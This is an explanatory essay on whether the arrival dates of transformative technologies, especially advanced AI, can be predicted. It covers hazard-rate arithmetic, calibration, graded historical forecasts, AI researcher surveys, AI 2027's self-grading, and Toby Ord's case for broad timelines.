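# Can the timing of transformative technological change be predicted?

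## What is being predicted when someone forecasts the date of a technology?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what new machines and methods people will develop, and when. Governments and companies do it because many of their decisions take years to have an effect. A power station or weapons programme started today, for example, will have to work in the world of ten or twenty years from now. Forecasts matter most for transformative technologies, those that change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The usual examples are steam power and, as a possible future case, advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

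Forecasts of this kind mix up three questions: whether the technology will come, what form it will take, and when it will arrive. For powered flight, some of these were much easier to answer than others. Birds fly, so centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane it was reasonable to think that something heavier than air could stay up. The form was much less clear. Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with flapping wings, but the aeroplane that eventually worked had fixed wings and propellers. The example of birds gave no indication of when a working aeroplane would be built.

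A wrong idea of how a technology will develop can also produce a wrong date. In October 1903 the *New York Times* ran an article on flying machines that reasoned from evolution. If nature needs a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to evolve a machine. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later. The newspaper's estimate was wrong because it assumed that invention is slow, blind and cumulative, like the evolution of a wing. The passage appears in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity.

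### Which event?

The *Times* article referred to a machine that would "really fly", which is not quite a datable event. A milestone is the exact event that a forecaster is dating, and flight has several candidates. The Wrights made their first powered flights in December 1903, each carrying one man for less than a minute. The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened in January 1914 and carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida. Mass air travel began no earlier than the jet airliners of the late 1950s, and later in most countries. Someone who said in 1900 that "the flying machine" was less than twenty years off would have been right about the first flight and the first airline, but about four decades too early for mass travel.

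AI forecasts also differ in what they predict. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work; others concern superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats the gap between the two as a separate forecasting problem. AI that improves AI would shorten the gap, but shortages of computing power could lengthen it, as could training data that makes progress easier within the human range than beyond it. Two people can also give different dates for general AI without disagreeing, if they define it differently. In July 2026, the question list on Metaculus, a forecasting website, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

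### A date as a spread of probabilities

A timing forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which people reach a stated milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that people reach the milestone by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Her median is 2040, since she thinks people are as likely as not to reach it by then. Her 80% interval runs from 2030 to 2075. Her mode, the most likely year, might be 2034.

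The mode falls before the median here because the distribution is lopsided, as it usually is for technologies. An invention cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late. So a forecaster who quotes her mode will sound bolder than one who quotes her median, even if they hold the same beliefs. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that nobody ever reaches the milestone has no date by which she is 90% sure it will be reached, so she has to give her interval on the assumption that the technology will arrive.

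A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. Over many forecasts, the true date then falls inside her 80% interval about 80% of the time and before it about 10% of the time. Calibration is therefore hard to judge from a single case. Superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that AI did so in July of that year. That one miss is compatible with perfect calibration, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. It becomes evidence of bias only if the same people keep missing in the same direction.

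Calibration is also easier if a forecaster is vague. An 80% interval from next year to the year 3000 may well contain the true date, but nobody could plan around it. A skilled forecaster gives the narrowest interval that honestly reflects their uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this interval may still be wide for transformative technologies. There have been too few of these technologies for anyone to build a long track record of forecasting them alone.

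### The hazard rate

A hypothetical forecaster with better information than anyone has can help show how wide an honest interval should be. Suppose she knows the exact hazard rate of some milestone, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The rate stays at 5% a year until the milestone occurs.

The chance that the milestone still lies ahead after *t* years is then e^(−0.05*t*). It falls to one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.05, or about 14 years, which is the median wait. It falls to 0.9 after about 2 years and to 0.1 after about 46, so her 80% interval runs from 2 to 46 years even though she knows the rate exactly. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and for a forecaster who does not know which of two rates is correct.

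| Hazard rate per year | 10% chance by | Median wait | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | 35 years | 115 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 2% or 10%, equally likely | 2 years | 14 years | 80 years |

For any constant rate, the late end of the interval is about 22 times as far away as the early end, because a higher rate brings both ends closer in the same proportion. The last row has the same median as the 5% row, so two forecasters could both say "about 14 years" even though one of them thinks a very long wait is much more likely.

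With a constant hazard, the most likely single year for the event is always the next one. If ten years pass and nothing happens, the median wait is still 14 years, so the median date has moved back ten years. For the forecaster in the last row, the median wait gets longer, because each year without the event is evidence for the lower rate. After 14 such years she should think it about 75% likely that the true rate is 2%, and her median wait from that point is about 23 years.

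Forecast dates for AI have instead moved earlier. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Metaculus community expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when forecasting in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. If the forecasters had assumed a fixed chance of arrival each year, their expected date would have moved two years later over that time. It moved sixteen years earlier, so they must have revised their estimate of that chance. Large revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier distributions gave too little weight to early dates, though two revisions are limited evidence.

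No real technology has a constant hazard. For powered flight, the hazard was close to zero while engines were too heavy for the power they gave, and it rose quickly once light petrol engines existed. A steep rise narrows the interval. Forecasters can do much better than the table if they can see the rise coming because a measurable input is growing on a steady trend, but they may do worse if they can't.

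### Can the endpoint be easier than the date?

A forecaster can be nearly certain that a technology will arrive without being able to say when. If it has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it arrives within a century is over 99%, but even the most likely decade, the first, has only about a 40% chance of being the one in which it arrives.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues that predictability need not fall off with distance in time. A traveller's position one hour into her journey may be highly unpredictable, while it is predictable that she will be at her destination after five hours. For technology, he offers the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology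 could provide. Neglecting a line of research may only delay a capability, because general progress in instruments and understanding can later make that research easy enough to complete with a tiny effort.

The traveller example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than it seems to. We can say the trip will take five hours because we know how long the road is, how fast she goes and that she means to arrive. We usually know none of this about an undeveloped technology, so the conjecture gives no dates. Bostrom allows that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that if history were re-run, the industrial revolution might have come at a very different time or not at all.

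Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction between "easy calls" and "hard calls", in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book. It is an easy call that your lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can say which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can track its molecules. They count it as an easy call that people will eventually build what physics allows. The date is a hard call, and they decline to make it. Their historical example is Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions correctly. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. They also insist, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that ignorance of the date is no reason to think the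 date is far off. This follows from the arithmetic above, because a wide interval includes early dates as well as late ones.

The claim about endpoints could be wrong for several reasons, some of which Bostrom names himself. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even as research continues elsewhere. Research as a whole might stop. People also may not use a capability once they have it, which matters if the milestone is an effect on the economy.

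The comparison with physics also overstates how predictable technology is. The ice cube is an easy call because it contains so many molecules that their individual differences average out, and the lottery is one because we know the odds. A technology arrives only once, and nobody has a list of the ways it might arrive. Quirk objects that the analogy suggests a confidence close to that of natural law, and notes that the book itself includes an easy call that failed: in 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die in her plane crash, but she survived. An outcome is also much harder to predict than a melting ice cube when people can choose to avoid it. Quirk's final example, which is more telling, is the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. In his view, they were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die".

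One way to check such claims is to ask for predictions about the time in between. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Chemists can often predict the final state of a reaction while knowing little about its short-lived intermediate stages, but they have long experience of how reactions end. Nobody has comparable experience with transformative technologies, so if a forecaster is sure of the endpoint but has no view about anything earlier, it is fair to ask what that certainty is based on.

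### Where the unpredictability comes from

Two kinds of system matter particularly for predicting dates. One is the chaotic system, which has fixed rules but in which tiny differences at the start grow until detailed prediction fails. The weather is the standard example, and Saltzstein's *Chaos & An Unpredictable Tomorrow* adds the brain, the stock market, evolution and history.

In a strategic system, what happens depends on agents who base their choices on what they expect one another to do. Two laboratories racing for the same invention are an example, since either may speed up after hearing a rumour about the other.

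The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew up a longer catalogue in his book *After Virtue*. He took from Machiavelli the thought that Fortune can overturn any prediction, however good, and argued that the unpredictability of human affairs is systematic. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, gives his four sources:

- **Conceptual innovation.** Nobody can predict a radically new idea in detail without already having it, a point that Karl Popper turned into a general argument against predicting the growth of knowledge. Historians may explain afterwards why the idea came when it did, but an event that people can explain is not always one that they could have predicted.
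- **One's own undecided choices.** People cannot vouch for what their future selves will decide. A minister who has yet to decide whether to fund a reactor cannot work out its opening date by treating her own decision as a fact to look up.
- **The game-like character of social life.** People act on imperfect knowledge and take advantage of one another's, and they cannot list in advance everyone who will join the game. A company that hides its prototype makes its rivals' forecasts worse on purpose.
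- **Contingency.** Some things are plain accident. A fire in a workshop can cost an inventor a year.

MacIntyre thought some of human life was predictable, because people keep to schedules, large numbers show statistical regularities, and nature and social conditions have regular effects. But he thought predictive error would never go away, and that it might be more common in some areas than in others.

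How much follows from this is disputed. MacIntyre (1972), in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences*, concluded that attempts to explain society scientifically are bound to fail, because such explanations need a kind of predictability that social events lack. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the argument, which on her reading would abolish social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but traced the unpredictability instead to the fact that many human events are partly made up of how the people in them understand what they are doing. Taylor's point applies rather well to milestones. Whether a given machine counts as "general intelligence" depends partly on what people mean by the term when the machine appears, and that meaning can shift while the forecast is still open.

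Someone forecasting the date of a milestone needs to know how strongly the four sources affect that milestone, not whether social science is possible. *Human Unpredictability Is Overrated*, by the historian Peter Turchin, rejects the claim that constant innovation rules out any long-sustained pattern in history. Turchin observes that some activities require people to be predictable, as dancing with a partner does. Large groups are often easier still to predict. An individual suicide is very hard to predict, but the number in the United States in 2026 can be predicted to within a small margin. The first demonstration of a technology is a single event, so the forecaster cannot rely on averaging. Its later spread through an economy combines millions of separate decisions, so once the first machine works, the date of mass use may be easier to forecast than the date of the first demonstration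 was.

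## How accurate have forecasts of technology dates been?

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. Rutherford was judging the method he knew, firing charged particles at atoms, and he was right that it used far more energy than it released. Fermi's reactor relied on nuclear fission, which was not discovered until the end of 1938.

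Forecasters of fusion power have instead been too optimistic. Homi Bhabha, who presided over the 1955 United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted there that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The first experiment to get more energy out of a fusion target than the lasers delivered to it took place in December 2022, at the National Ignition Facility in California, and no power station sells fusion electricity yet.

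Pairs like this are easy to collect and prove little, because people remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly. To find out how often forecasters get dates right, someone has to grade a whole set of old forecasts by a fixed rule for what counts as correct.

### Grading old forecasts

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) evaluates a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Kahn and Wiener considered each one "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century, but fewer than half had arrived by 2000. If "very likely" means a chance of 80% or more, they were badly overconfident. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. To explain the difference, Albright pointed to computing's long record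 of rising performance and falling cost, which forecasters could extrapolate.

A single deadline 33 years away is a weak test of timing, though, because an innovation that appeared in 1970 scored the same as one that appeared in 1999, and one that appeared in 2003 scored the same as one that never appeared.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, looked at both whether predicted events had happened and how far off the dates were. Of the nine forecast attributes they compared, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative forecasts were best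 on dates, so experts seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Some of the advantage of quantitative methods may come from their subjects, since nobody can fit a curve to a technology that has no data yet. The forecasters were about as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early, which counts against the common belief that they are always too optimistic.

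Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), in *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a more favorable result. They asked experts to judge how far forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 had come true. Overall accuracy was "quite high" by several measures. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects. Here too, the experts judged whether something existed by a target year, and they finished before that year arrived.

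In all three studies, forecasters did better on computing and information than on most other subjects. Albright's explanation, that computing had steady trends, is plausible. Another possible explanation, which gives forecasters less credit, is that forecasts about information technology are easier to fulfill. A working piece of software may be enough for a forecast to count as correct, while a new kind of engine has to be physically built.

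### Why the scores are hard to trust

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that it leaves the question mostly open. Most old forecasts are too vague to grade without first deciding what they meant. Few came with probabilities, so a grader can count hits but cannot tell whether the forecaster was calibrated. It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were. A prediction in 1990 that computers would get faster counts as a hit but shows no skill, so a hit rate of 70% could reflect either great skill or easy questions.

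Selection makes this problem worse, because graders can find only the forecasts that somebody thought worth publishing and keeping. These may differ from the forecasts that companies and ministries relied on.

Graders also know what happened and can stretch a vague forecast to fit it. How accurate a forecast appears therefore depends on how strictly it is graded, as a recent example from AI shows. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author later worked with Kokotajlo, says "He got it all right" but then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He predicted that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022.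 He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

The essay was an impressive description of what was coming, and a grader who cares about content could reasonably count the first two items as hits. But their timing forecasts were poor, because both events arrived in less than half the time Kokotajlo had allowed.

### Asking AI researchers

People have been predicting the date of human-level AI since 1950, so it is one of the few technologies with a long series of forecasts for roughly the same milestone. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of these forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The predictions looked similar whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or could still come true.

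Someone who believed that human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't arrived already, could say "twenty years" every year in good faith, even though the receding date looks like evasion. A median wait of 20 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2012 without human-level AI was about 12%. Its absence by 2012 is therefore evidence against the repeated "twenty years" forecasts, but not decisive evidence.

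Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has put similar questions to large numbers of AI researchers, which makes their forecasts easier to compare over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. The researchers asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results of a fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September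 2026.

| Survey taken | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the middle column hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 overview by Convergence Analysis, includes older surveys that show the dates have not always moved earlier. In 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got a 50% date of 2040 from 550 experts. Surveys by other teams in 2018 and 2019, with slightly easier milestones, gave 2068 and 2060. Researchers in late 2024 therefore gave a date close to the one experts had given more than a decade before. These surveys used different samples and definitions, which explains part of the swings.

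The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2023 put the automation of all occupations 69 years after that of all tasks, and respondents in 2024 put it 56 years after, so at least one of the two answers must be off by decades. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. People asked about occupations first had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated, and then think of one that would be among the last to go, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

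The format of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's median for all tasks was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, so the format moved the date by 17 years, more than the news of 2023 did. The trend toward earlier dates still holds, because AI Impacts mixed both formats in every survey, and even the later of the two medians in 2023 was earlier than the combined figure for 2022.

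Respondents do not seem to have based their overall dates on their dates for individual tasks. The same surveys asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, while the date for all tasks together moved thirteen years earlier. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 original tasks moved later, even though the overall date moved earlier. The simpler explanation is that many respondents had a general feeling about AI and expressed it as a year, though the answers could also be consistent if, for example, people came to see the hardest tasks as less hard.

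Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their subject. The 2024 survey probably also had a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts sampled people who publish at six academic venues, and according to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks this under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. About one in ten of the people invited responded.

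For these reasons the median year is a poor summary of survey forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the distribution instead. It combines the answers on tasks and occupations to give a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to plan around than a single year such as 2047, but it is closer to what the surveyed researchers believe.

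### Dates that move

Forecasters who update in public let readers see how much their predictions change. According to Convergence Analysis, the Metaculus community moved its date for general AI from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. Its July 2026 forecast was October 2032, though this may answer a slightly different question. If the two are comparable, the date changed by about a year in the two and a half years after that ten-year shift.

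The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has also moved its dates in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but it was 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and the group's dates got later over the rest of 2025. By early 2026 he expected the full automation of coding in 2029, while his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. During 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* because newspapers had misreported the changes, including the Guardian, whose headline was that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity".

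A forecaster who changes her date has not necessarily made a mistake, since she should change it when she learns something new. If she is calibrated, she cannot predict the direction of her next revision, so over time her date should move both earlier and later. The years in which nearly everyone moved earlier look worse, because a forecaster who expects to shorten her timeline next year should shorten it now. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept the same date since 1999, when he predicted human-level AI for 2029. If he is right, he will deserve a good deal of credit, though a single success cannot show whether his method works.

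### One year ahead

Long-range forecasts of AI have mostly not come due. Forecasts for the next year or two have, and several groups have now graded them.

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared the 421 answers with what happened. About half of the questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems.

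| Benchmark | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, especially as some scores had to rise a long way to match them. But OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which raised the starting point on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had an easier task than the table suggests.

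The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

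The faster a quantity grows, the less a given error in forecasting its amount matters when converted to an error in timing. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue started the year at about $6.4 billion. If it then grew at a constant percentage rate, it passed the forecast $16 billion around the end of July. The forecasters were therefore wrong by a factor of nearly two about the amount, but by only about five months about the date.

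*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) grades the group's own scenario by the pace of progress. A score of 1 means that a quantity advanced as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. The group had expected the best system to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but it had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

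The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions were graded. The group averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. The fifteen individual predictions had a higher mean, 0.75, and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concerned computing power and most of those were on pace. To its credit, the group preferred the method that made its scenario look worse. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress was at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored especially badly, but one of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

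The group rated the scenario's descriptive passages more favourably, finding them mostly on pace. Judgements such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate" are open to Muehlhauser's complaint about vague claims, and the group admits that one of the predictions was already true when it published.

The scenario had AI begin to accelerate its own development about 21 months after publication. At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which puts the start in late 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. So although progress in the first year was about a third slower than the scenario predicted, the scenario may turn out to be only a year or two early. That holds only if the rest of the scenario is right, and a year of data on benchmarks and revenue is weak evidence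 of whether automated research will accelerate as it describes.

### Experts who were too slow

Half of the AI Digest's readers, an unusual group, expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has recruited a broader group and found a different error.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that have since come due. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%. All four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of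 language models after 2022, so they are closer to one miss than to four independent ones.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but they captured 0.01 million. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in heavy equipment, as Albright's results on computers and other technologies might suggest.

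Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and AI has very quickly reached or approached some of the levels the panel forecast. In late 2025, FRI asked the panel for the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert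 expected. However, a reader of the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had already solved three different problems.

AI also came close to one of the panel's later forecasts for the end of 2026 within three weeks of the survey opening. The panellists answered the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

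Yet the same panel puts AGI a long way off. Its definition is demanding. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the median at 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs and include the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves to the late 2050s.

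### Does accuracy at short range carry over?

If the panel's members keep underestimating how much AI will improve over months, they may also be underestimating how much it will improve over decades, and their date may be too late.

How large the correction should be depends on what forecasters are uncertain about. Suppose a forecaster thinks she knows how much more progress AGI requires and has misjudged only the speed. If progress turns out to be twice as fast as she thought, she should halve her estimate of the remaining time. But she may instead be mainly unsure how much more progress is required, because she does not know which further abilities AGI would need. In that case, a surprisingly high benchmark score is evidence that systems are improving quickly, but it reduces her uncertainty only a little.

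People who disagree about dates often disagree about how much benchmarks show. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that the date is several decades away. This disagreement explains much of their difference, and they could still largely agree about next year's scores. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas an AI company's own research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. An AI could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to take over the company's research.

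Nobody has yet found a way to identify the best long-range forecasters from their short-range scores. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of the coming century, though this result concerns the size of risks and so bears on dates only indirectly.

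Particular abilities can also arrive in jumps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which language models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how common such jumps are and whether better methods would make them predictable. If the last obstacle to a milestone is overcome in such a jump, a forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly until that year and still get the milestone's date wrong.

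Short-range results can at least rule out some views. Anyone who believed in 2022 that language models were about to stop improving was wrong. Revenue is also some evidence, because customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores. Even the bullish readers of the AI Digest greatly underestimated revenue.

The arrival of the milestone may not settle who was right, either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 online survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 52% thought reaching it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that researchers could argue for years after AGI arrives about whether it has arrived.

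### Broad timelines

If experts disagree and their records do not show whom to trust, a forecaster still has to decide what to believe. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than have short or long timelines, and plan for the whole range.

The first of his two reasons is that well-informed people have kept disagreeing for years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Erdil's median date for automating all remote work was 2045. A forecaster who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, but between equals that should happen about half the time.

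Ord's second reason is that the experts' own probability distributions are already wide. Kokotajlo's timelines are usually considered extremely short, and his median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. He considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who properly understood this distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. He thinks this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

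Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years away, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If the event had a constant, known chance of happening each year and the same median wait, the interval would run from only about 2 to 40 years. Ord's interval extends further because he is unsure what that chance is.

Ord warns planners against two mistakes. One is to treat a wide range of possible dates as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early dates. They may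 be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

One objection to how Ord uses disagreement is that peers deserve equal weight only if they have equally good evidence. A forecaster who has studied the arguments closely may have grounds to trust her own view over the average. Also, if forecasters all move towards each other's views, their opinions stop being independent, and a later reader who sees ten experts agree may be counting one argument ten times. Ord's case is still hard to reject for anyone without special knowledge, because track records do little to identify which experts are right.

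Others accept Ord's wide distribution but reject the plans he draws from it. They argue that the decision depends on how much effort can achieve in each future, as well as on how likely that future is. Effort may achieve more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on making it safe and because policies are easier to design for a world that resembles the present one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and that work aimed at that case would do four times as much good there as work aimed at later dates would do if AI comes later. The two kinds of work then have the same expected value, and with any larger multiplier, work on the early case has more. Ord agrees that early work is more neglected and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late, so the dispute is largely about the size of the multiplier. Critics add that preparations for early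 arrival usually remain useful if AI comes late, while a twenty-year project is worth little if AI arrives in three years.

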